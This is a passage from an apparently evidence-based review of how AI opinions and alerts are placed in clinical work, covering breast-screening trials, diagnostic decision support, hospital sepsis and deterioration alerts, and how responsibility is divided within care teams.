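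A British study had data from those later years. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, report on old mammograms from 50,000 women whose health the NHS had followed for 39 months. The AI replaced the second reader, and 22 qualified readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it under the rules of their local screening service. Xi and Golden (2026), two members of the Google team that developed the AI, describe the results in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. After arbitration, the workflow with the AI performed about as well as the one with two human readers. But the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged for recall. Most of these women had hard-to-see cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or at the next one.

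In the companion NHS analysis, the AI alone detected more cancers than the first human reader without raising more false alarms, but much of that advantage was gone by the time the panels finished. Xi and Golden conclude that readers need to trust the AI more and get better explanations from it. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect much from explanations, and more trust would help only if readers placed it in the correct flags.

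Panels also have good reasons to overrule an AI. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI served as an additional reader and flagged 1,345 mammograms (12.4%) for another look. Senior readers recalled 55 of those women and found 11 cancers. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have meant worrying and testing 1,290 more women. A spot that has looked the same for years is much less alarming than a new one, and the readers dismissed over half of the flags after comparing the image with the woman's earlier mammograms, which this AI did not take into account.

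The threshold seems to matter as much as trust. The researchers simulated a stricter threshold that would have sent only 896 mammograms for another look and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. A hospital that uses independent reading should at least keep a list of the AI-only flags its panels dismiss and check it against the cancer register two or three years later to learn whether the panels are filtering out false alarms or cancers.

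### The AI decides how many people look

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 rather than replacing a particular reader. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which tested the same software on other mammograms. About 90% of women therefore had a single human reader. The AI also helped the radiologists look for suspicious spots.

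MASAI is the strongest trial of any placement of the AI's opinion because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard double reading and then followed them to see who developed cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises the detection results, which came first. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and required 44% less reading. In an interim analysis that Sánchez reviews, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

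Finding more cancers is not enough to show that the arrangement is safe, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The interval cancers are a better test. If removing the second reader from most mammograms let dangerous cancers through, more of them should turn up in the next two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that they did not:

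| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial.

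The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity rises whether screening finds more cancers or fewer interval cancers appear. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply roughly 75 more cancers found at screening with the AI but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help distinguish the two.

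This placement is weakest when the AI gives a cancer a low score. The mammogram then gets only one reader, who may read it less carefully because of the score. In the study of software versions, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers, which most needed a second reader, would have gone to a single reader.

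A newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%). The update mostly helped with cancers that radiologists could already see. A hospital that judged it by the 93.5% figure would think the AI had become a better safeguard against radiologists' mistakes, although it still missed about the same share of the cancers they missed.

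MASAI's results still outweigh this worry, because readers in the trial faced the same risk and interval cancers did not increase. But the trial tested one version of one AI at one threshold, in a programme where the second readers had been human until then. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, while false positives fell. Other changes may have contributed to this before-and-after difference, but it suggests that MASAI's result was not a fluke.

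### The AI stays silent until the reader finds nothing

Germany's PRAIM study tested a placement of the AI's opinion designed to limit automation bias. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. A radiologist using the AI software first read the mammogram without any marks on it. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert, which the researchers call the safety net, showed where to look. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

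In the AI group of 260,739 women, the safety net worked as follows:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had found nothing, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The consensus discussion recalled the woman | 541 |
| She had breast cancer | 204 |

Those 204 cancers were 12% of all the cancers in the AI group, and Eisemann and colleagues believe that screening would otherwise have missed them. The AI issued alerts for 0.9% of mammograms, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In GEMINI, the AI sent 12.4% of mammograms for another look, and about one in 122 of those led to a cancer diagnosis. The programmes and the software differ, but a rare alert is probably easier to take seriously. However, an AI that alerts rarely does not flag cancers it rates as only moderately suspicious.

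Nobody yet knows what happened to the women whose mammograms triggered the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. The researchers plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up. This placement of the AI lets each radiologist dismiss its alert without consulting anyone, whereas in ScreenTrustCAD two people had to discuss the AI's flags. In PRAIM, the other radiologist could still send the mammogram to the consensus discussion.

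Overall, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate did not increase. PRAIM wasn't randomised, though. Its radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the mammograms it had tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old one had better tools for studying a suspicious image. This put more cancers in the comparison group. Without any correction, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it.

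The researchers corrected for the bias by giving the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI. They tested this method on a pretend intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%, but with a range of about 10% in either direction. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never have done so. Some of the authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

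The AI in PRAIM tagged nearly 60% of the AI group's mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists could see the tag before they opened the image, so the design was AI-first for those women. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram with the tag and 67 seconds on one without it. The difference may reflect a sensible use of their time or automation bias.

In the paper's data, radiologists who used the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the AI considered normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Radiologists who submitted their reports without the AI software found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms, or 2.3 per 10,000. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists look less closely, but the comparison is rough because the numbers of cancers are very small and the radiologists chose which software to use. They also recalled slightly more of the tagged women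 when using the AI (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't fit with careless reading.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. On average, that system looks better than ordinary double reading, but the 20 women with cancer would have received a clear result because no radiologist would have had the chance to catch the mistake.

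### First or second opinion in general diagnosis

Outside screening, one clinician usually makes the first diagnosis for a patient with chest pain or a fever, so there is no second reader for the AI to replace. The designer's main choice is whether the clinician sees the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the randomised trial in which clinicians with AI scored no better than the AI alone. Clinicians who had the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%. The groups were too small for a difference of three percentage points to show that one order is better. Both groups did better than clinicians without the AI, which suggests that a hospital can ask its clinicians to give their own opinion first and keep most of the benefit.

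Whether clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter more where they are short of time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments in which people in a hurry stuck with whatever answer they had first. When people saw an AI's prediction at the start, those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. When people gave their own answer first, those with more time were more willing to change it to the AI's. A rushed clinician will therefore tend to keep the mistakes in whichever opinion came first, the AI's or their own.

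Judging before seeing the AI's answer also has drawbacks that supporters of this approach sometimes overlook. In the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, delaying the AI's answer or requiring a provisional decision could make people less likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Users also found such systems less useful. In an experiment on choosing medications under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were faster than those who judged first, and about as accurate. None of those participants were experts, so the results may not apply to a doctor who recognises the illness immediately.

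The most extensive trial of a language model in everyday care brought in the AI's opinion in a way closer to PRAIM's safety net. AI Consult ran in the background while clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, filled in patients' records. It checked their decisions at key points of an outpatient visit and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Green required no action, yellow offered advice that the clinician could choose to read, and red required the clinician to look at the advice before continuing.

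Penda Health and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. These are relative reductions, so many errors remained. OpenAI supplied the model and Penda built the tool, so both had an interest in a good result. Because the reviewers judged what clinicians had written down, better notes could account for part of the improvement.

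AI Consult and the German safety net have a practical advantage over a compulsory second opinion because they interrupt clinicians only when a decision raises a concern, and by then the clinician has already formed a view. But after a few thousand green signals, a clinician may start to treat green as proof that the diagnosis is right, which would lead to omission errors when the AI misses a problem.

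### Information without an answer

Some researchers would rather the AI gave no opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025), a pediatric intensive care doctor and two computer scientists argue that most "decision support" is misnamed because it gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgment. They give the example of two patients who have identical measurements at one moment, though one is getting worse and the other is recovering. A model that uses only those measurements makes the same prediction for both. A display of how each patient has changed over the past day would show the doctor the difference.

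Mastrianni and colleagues tested this approach in the emergency care of severely injured children, where there is little room for delay or error. Thirty-five doctors and other providers from six US health systems judged 12 simulated cases online under time pressure, deciding whether each child needed a life-saving intervention, either a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each participant worked with no AI in some cases, with a display that organised the patient's information in others, and with the same display plus a recommendation in the rest. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

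Participants were more likely to decide correctly when the AI gave them information and a recommendation than when they had no AI. Information alone did not significantly improve their decisions. However, the difference between the two AI conditions was not significant, so it remains unclear from this experiment, which had 35 participants, whether the recommendation added anything. Neither kind of support made people slower.

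The timing may explain why wrong recommendations did so little harm. The display filled up as the case unfolded, but the AI's recommendation appeared only at the end, when many participants had already made up their minds. Some liked being able to check their decision, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

In a real resuscitation, the team learns about a child's injuries in an unpredictable order, so the AI can either recommend something early, on incomplete data, or wait until its advice is more accurate but possibly too late. Mastrianni and colleagues identify this trade-off as a main obstacle to using recommendations in emergencies. Participants in their study worked alone, but in a resuscitation room with eight people, a recommendation displayed on the wall might end a useful discussion.

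Organised information can also mislead, because somebody has to choose what the display highlights, and a doctor in a hurry may not look for what it leaves out. But organised information doesn't give the team an answer to copy, and it may help them keep their skills. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people making decisions about nutrition learned more when the AI showed only its explanations than when it also showed a recommendation. On the invented round, a display with the patient's weight in large type would have helped the nurse more than the dose alone.

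### Average accuracy and rare errors

The evidence seems to conflict on whether clinicians should assess a case before seeing the AI's output. Judging first keeps their assessment independent. However, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, did better than a sequential hand-off. Liu and colleagues also found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinician and AI together did better than either alone less often than expected.

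Part of the conflict may come from the word "sequential", which also describes a process in which the AI finishes its work and passes the case to a doctor. That doctor has no independent judgment to protect. Combining 52 studies may hide such differences. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) warns that findings about an AI in one role, such as a second opinion, may not apply when it is used as an alarm or a reference book. The *Ten Years* review had the same problem with breast screening when it pooled ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study of single readers with AI. It then advised against using the pooled result because the three studies addressed different questions.

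Both sides can be right, because average accuracy and how often clinicians catch the AI's errors are different measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians who see its answer from the start accept 98% of its correct answers and reject 20% of its wrong ones. Clinicians who judge first are more attached to their own view, so they accept only 94% of the correct answers but reject half of the wrong ones. Assume also that clinicians who reject a wrong answer always find the right one.

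| | AI's answer visible from the start | Clinician judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 941 | 918 |
| AI errors that get through | 40 | 25 |
| Correct AI answers rejected | 19 | 57 |

Showing the AI's answer from the start gives better average accuracy, but having clinicians judge the case first lets fewer of the AI's errors reach the patient. Judging first stops 15 more of the AI's errors and causes 38 more rejections of good advice, so it is worthwhile only if an AI error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a rejected correct answer. That may well be true for a dose that could kill, but it probably isn't for a choice between two similar antibiotics.

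Most trials can't supply the numbers for this calculation because they contain too few AI errors. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a trial with 500 decisions will include about 10 of its mistakes. A trial that size can measure average accuracy reasonably well, but 10 mistakes are far too few to compare how many errors get through under two different placements. Researchers can plant errors, as several groups did in the experiments on automation bias, although people may behave differently when mistakes are common. Or they can run a trial the size of MASAI, which needed more than 100,000 women to record about 175 interval cancers.

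Until such numbers exist, the choice has to depend partly on how much time is available. A mammogram can wait a day for two independent readings and a discussion, and screening programmes already pay for most of that work. In a resuscitation, a compulsory first judgment is worth having only if it takes no extra time. The vasopressor order is in between. The junior doctor has to type a dose anyway, so the software could let her type it first and show the AI's number only if the two are far apart. This would alert her to mistakes that the AI hadn't made, and make her less likely to copy the AI's mistakes. But if she and the AI both used the same wrong weight, their numbers would match and no alert would appear.

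## Who receives an alert and what happens next

A radiologist reading a mammogram is already looking for signs of cancer, but a patient on a general ward can get worse for an hour with nobody in the room and the doctor on another floor. An alert there has to bring somebody to the bed. The score crosses a threshold, a message reaches someone, that person reads the chart, somebody examines the patient, and a doctor changes the treatment or decides not to. Hospitals have arranged these steps in different ways, and the arrangement seems to matter at least as much as the score.

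### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies a sepsis model that runs inside the electronic record and updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. More than half of US hospitals and health systems were using Epic's software in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the first version of the sepsis model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against past records at the University of Michigan.

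| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| Score reached the alert threshold | 6,971 (18%) |
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Sepsis that the model flagged | 843 (33% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis that the model missed | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis that the model flagged and doctors had not treated with antibiotics on time | 183 |

About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight of them to find one case. The last row is the most discouraging, because only one flagged patient in 38 had sepsis that doctors were treating late. Doctors had given most of the flagged sepsis patients antibiotics on time anyway.

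Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more.

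The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic trained the model on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can do well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model looked accurate when the researchers counted predictions it made after the relevant tests or treatments. Alerts that late may be correct, but they don't help the doctor.

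Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version was a single formula with fixed weights. The second combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. The second version still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

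That is a real improvement, so the 2021 figures don't fairly represent the current product. They remain relevant, though, because more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, according to Epic. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version at that time.

### The checking load on a ward

Suppose a 30-bed ward admits six patients a day, an invented figure. At Michigan's 2021 rates, the model would flag about eight patients a week, one of whom would have sepsis. Two more patients a week would have sepsis but trigger no alert. At 15 minutes per check, the staff would spend a seemingly manageable two hours a week on alerts. However, only about one alert every five weeks would be for a patient with sepsis whom doctors were treating late, and the staff would check 37 other patients in that time.

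The actual workload is higher because one check per patient isn't enough. The 12% is the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis at any time during the rest of the stay, so a nurse who finds nothing on Monday can't rule it out for Wednesday. The score can also cross the threshold many times for the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that even with the second version, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

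Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the number of messages considerably, but the remaining ones are no more accurate. It also prevents a new message if a patient gets much worse in the seventh hour.

A few false alarms may be enough to change how people respond. In *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason describe a home health nurse who began to delay her response to alerts after three false ones in a month. This is one anecdote in an opinion piece, but in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate.

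A hospital can reduce this burden with a better model, or it can change who does the checking. Kaiser Permanente, Duke and Stanford each tried a different route:

| | Who gets the alert first | Who brings it to the bedside | Who decides on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | A nurse working off-site | A rapid-response nurse with no patients of their own | The patient's physician |
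| Duke | A rapid-response nurse | The same nurse, by informing the emergency physician | The emergency physician |
| Stanford | The patient's own nurse and physician, together | Both of them | The medical team |

A rapid-response team is a group of hospital staff who go to any ward patient in sudden trouble.

### Kaiser Permanente's off-site nurses

Every hour, Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%, so most patients close to the threshold will have neither outcome in that time. It produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. On the imaginary 30-bed ward, that would be six alerts a week, close to the eight from Epic's first sepsis model.

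The ward staff don't see any of the alerts. Specially trained nurses off-site read the patient's chart and then call the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who does a structured assessment of the patient and contacts the physician. The physician can begin a rescue plan, such as an early move to intensive care, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The off-site nurses keep following the case to make sure the hospital carries out each step.

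*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the programme as Kaiser introduced it at 19 Californian hospitals, one after another, between 2016 and 2019. It compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the score would have triggered an alert if the programme had been running. In the 30 days after the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (confidence interval 10% to 22%). That would mean about three fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients on the wards.

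This is a large effect, and the study wasn't a randomised trial. Kaiser chose the order in which most hospitals joined for practical reasons, and many of the comparison patients came from earlier years. The researchers looked for treatment changes that could explain the lower mortality, such as more frequent measurements or different therapies, but found no consistent ones. They acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have been responsible.

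The results for patients without alerts are some evidence against that explanation. A better culture, or having an experienced nurse free at all hours, should have helped at least some of them too, but their mortality was only 3% lower with the programme, and the confidence interval includes no change. The benefit therefore probably came through the alerts, but this comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the two sets of nurses who acted on it. Nobody tested whether the same nurses would have done as well with a simpler score, or whether the algorithm would have helped without them. Kaiser Permanente (2020) itself credited the workflow and staff collaboration as well as the software.

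The route also has drawbacks. Kaiser could spread the cost of the off-site nurses across 21 hospitals, which a single hospital can't do. The filtering still leaves some extra work at the bedside. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid-response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, estimated in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess every alert, he said, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

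If Mitchell's estimate is right, those alerts are much more accurate than most in this field, though he may define a false alarm differently than a researcher would. His real objection is to the rule that staff must respond to every alert. Escobar and colleagues shared this concern, which is one reason they also checked the patients without alerts. They found no harm on average.

### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

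Duke University's health system began developing Sepsis Watch in 2016. Its earlier pop-up sepsis alerts had failed because overwhelmed staff learned to dismiss them, according to the press article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The developers trained the new deep learning system on 50,000 patient records. They also rerouted the alerts to rapid-response nurses, who then informed the emergency department doctors.

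*Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, examines what it took in practice for nurses to relay the software's alerts to doctors. The study found that the new system disrupted the hospital's usual flow of information and balance of power, since a nurse from another team was now bringing a doctor a computer's warning about the doctor's own patient. People had to repair these social arrangements before the technology could work as intended.

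Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts how the nurses did much of the repair, relying partly on their knowledge of the emergency team's schedule. For example, a doctor who gets a call during a resuscitation would probably forget it, but the same call ten minutes later could lead to a blood test. A nurse who also knows why the patient's heart rate is high can answer the doctor's first question. Hospitals rarely record this work or include it in job descriptions, so another hospital could buy the software without realising that it also needs people to do this work.

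These accounts explain how staff got the system working, but they don't measure whether fewer patients died, so they can't show whether the algorithm or the nurses reduced deaths. Duke replaced the model and the route for alerts at the same time. If doctors paid more attention to the new warnings than to the old pop-ups, either change could have been the reason. The research also wasn't entirely independent, because Elish co-authored the developers' own paper, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019).

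### Stanford's joint assessment

Stanford Hospital used another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 based on 31 measurements. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician both received an alert with a request to meet briefly and go through a checklist of possible reasons for the patient's decline. They had to consider preventive steps, but the programme didn't require any particular treatment.

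Alerting both the nurse and the physician was meant to get them to share what they knew. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the study protocol, explains that Stanford's nurses spend most of the day on one unit, while physicians move between many. Each may have information the other lacks, and without a prompt they may not talk until something goes wrong.

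*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used a regression discontinuity design to measure the effect. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as sick as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. If emergencies suddenly become less common at 65, the alert and the meeting are the most likely explanation. The researchers estimated the drop from 963 patients with peak scores within seven points of the threshold.

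The researchers counted calls to the rapid-response team, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests. At the threshold score of 65, the share of patients with at least one of these events fell by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. When the researchers widened the range of scores from seven points either side of the threshold to more than nine, the interval included zero. Deaths in hospital hardly changed (0.4 points lower, with a range of about six points either way). There was no significant drop at the threshold before the programme began or on units that didn't have it, which supports the view that the programme caused the fall in events.

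Changes in rapid-response calls and patient transfers are hard to interpret because they depend on staff decisions. If the nurse and physician have just met at the bedside, they may feel less need to call anyone else, even if the patient is no better off. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of wearable monitors on ordinary wards, found that calls to rapid-response teams fell in five studies, rose in two and stayed about the same in one. A rise or a fall could be an improvement, depending on whether the calls were needed.

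Stanford's programme provides the clearest evidence of the three about what caused the effect. Patients on either side of the threshold had the same nurses and hospital culture, so neither extra staff nor a general improvement in care can easily explain a sudden drop at the threshold of 65. But the study tested the alert and the meeting together. A meeting prompted by a different score, or held every afternoon for the three patients who worry the nurses most, might have worked just as well.

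### A better score with a worse result

Stanford's score, the Deterioration Index, may have contributed less than the meeting. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. The Deterioration Index did worse than NEWS, a score that a nurse can add up by hand from vital signs. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS gave a median warning of eight hours, compared with one hour for the Deterioration Index.

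Escobar and colleagues describe a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of NEWS that sent alerts to clinicians. The alerts produced no change in deaths or admissions to intensive care. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score.

The apparently better score had no effect when nurses could ignore its alerts, while the apparently worse one was followed by fewer emergencies when its alerts led a nurse and a physician to talk. The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals, patients and thresholds differed. A proper test would send the same alerts along two routes, chosen at random for each patient. Without such a test, a hospital about to pay for a more accurate model should at least ask what its staff do with the alerts they already get.

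### When no alert comes

All of these routes start with an alert, but often there is none. At the thresholds the hospitals chose, Kaiser's model caught 49% of deteriorations and Stanford's only about 20%. Epic's second sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the diagnostic criteria before the model had a usable score. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it would warn of about 42% of all cases.

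These omissions are harmless only if staff would have noticed the patient anyway. Nurses and doctors may begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well, like the students who missed dangerous prescriptions more often when the software gave no warning than when they had no software.

A simple calculation shows how much room there is for this. Suppose that staff without alerts notice 60% of deteriorating patients in time, an invented figure, and that they catch every patient the software flags. If the software flags a share s and staff notice a share x of the others, the total is:

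s + (1 − s)·x

With Kaiser's 49% sensitivity, x would have to fall from 60% to about 22% before the hospital was worse off than with no alerts. With Stanford's 20%, a fall to 50% would be enough. A less sensitive alert therefore leaves much less room for staff to become complacent. Both figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that flagged patients are no easier to spot than the others. If the software mainly flags patients whom doctors already suspect, as Epic's first model often did, it adds less to the total and leaves even less room for complacency.

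Kaiser's results for patients without alerts suggest that complacency was not a serious problem there. One possible reason is that ward staff never saw the scores, so low scores couldn't reassure them. Hospitals that show every patient's score on the ward lack this protection.

Staff are more likely to keep assessing patients without being prompted by an alert if those assessments are scheduled. Nurses can measure vital signs and examine patients at fixed times whatever the score, and staff on the ward round can ask the nurse which patient worries them most before anyone opens the list of alerts. Nurses should also be able to call the rapid-response team because a patient looks wrong, without waiting for a score to justify the call.

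The models also depend on nurses' routine checks. The second version of Epic's sepsis model relies on nurses' recorded assessments, along with vital signs and laboratory results, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. If nurses check less often because they trust the alert, the model has older data and, like the nurses, becomes more likely to miss a patient with sepsis.

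Nurses also notice things the record doesn't contain. UC Davis Health in California spent about a year testing BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a unit where patients were at risk of bleeding in the brain. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that the early signs of such a stroke can be slurred speech or a patient who is hard to wake, neither of which the sensor measured. She said nurses were recognising the sickest patients much faster than the device. The hospital gave a milder reason for dropping it, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

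A hospital can check for silent failures by reviewing patients who deteriorated without an alert and asking who noticed them and when. Reviewing only the alerts would miss these failures. The research can miss some of them too. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so their figures don't count a case as missed if both the software and the doctors missed it.

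### When an alert becomes an order

An alert can also lead to too much action. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who came to his emergency department a few years earlier with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs.

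The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, so this is one nurse's account.

The alert may well have been correct, since nothing in Hart's story rules out sepsis. The problem arose in the next step, and a more accurate model wouldn't have solved it. A score that meant "this patient may have sepsis" triggered a protocol suited to most patients with sepsis, which led to an instruction to give this patient fluids. The instruction Hart received no longer conveyed the score's uncertainty. Hart's objection was about the patient's kidneys, but it sounded like a refusal to treat sepsis.

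Such conflicts seem to occur, but it's hard to tell how common they are. Nogueira and Gleason cite a survey of 2,300 nurses by the largest US nurses' union. Among nurses who worked where AI heavily directs care, 69% said that it routinely contradicted their own judgment, and most said that they couldn't override it. These figures are second-hand, and the 69% leaves out nurses in workplaces where AI has a smaller role. Nurses who were angry about AI may also have been keener to respond.

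Clinicians can find it hard to override an alert even where the rules allow it. Modi describes hospitals that track how often clinicians override the software, and clinicians who feel they have to justify ignoring its advice more than following it. In such hospitals, a clinician can follow an alert with one click but must give a written reason to reject it, and perhaps talk to a manager. A tired nurse may follow an alert she doesn't believe, and the hospital's statistics will count her as agreeing with it. A low override rate could therefore mean that the alerts are good or that disagreeing with them is too much trouble.

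The Kaiser and Stanford programmes followed an alert with an assessment rather than a fixed treatment. This is harder to arrange for sepsis, where delay is dangerous and a protocol saves time. But Hart needed only a moment at the bedside to see the catheter. A sepsis protocol could include a check by the nurse for reasons not to give fluids, such as failing kidneys or a weak heart, before anyone starts them.

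## Dividing authority and responsibility within the team

Adam Hart could refuse to start the fluid, but only a physician could order a different treatment. If he had started it as instructed and the woman's lungs had filled with fluid, investigators would have found his name beside the infusion. They might never have looked at the people who wrote the sepsis protocol or chose the software.

Responsibility is the duty to make a decision well and to answer for it afterwards. It differs from liability, the legal obligation to compensate for harm. An injured patient needs somebody to explain what happened and put it right. But a hospital that blames someone who couldn't have prevented the injury treats that person unfairly and leaves the real cause in place for the next patient.

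### One named consultant and a team in the loop

NHS hospitals assign each admitted patient a named "responsible" consultant, a senior doctor who answers for that patient's care. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a way of concentrating responsibility for a team's work in one person. Junior doctors, nurses and pharmacists still keep the duties of their own professions, and each specialist in a joint decision may remain answerable for their own part of it.

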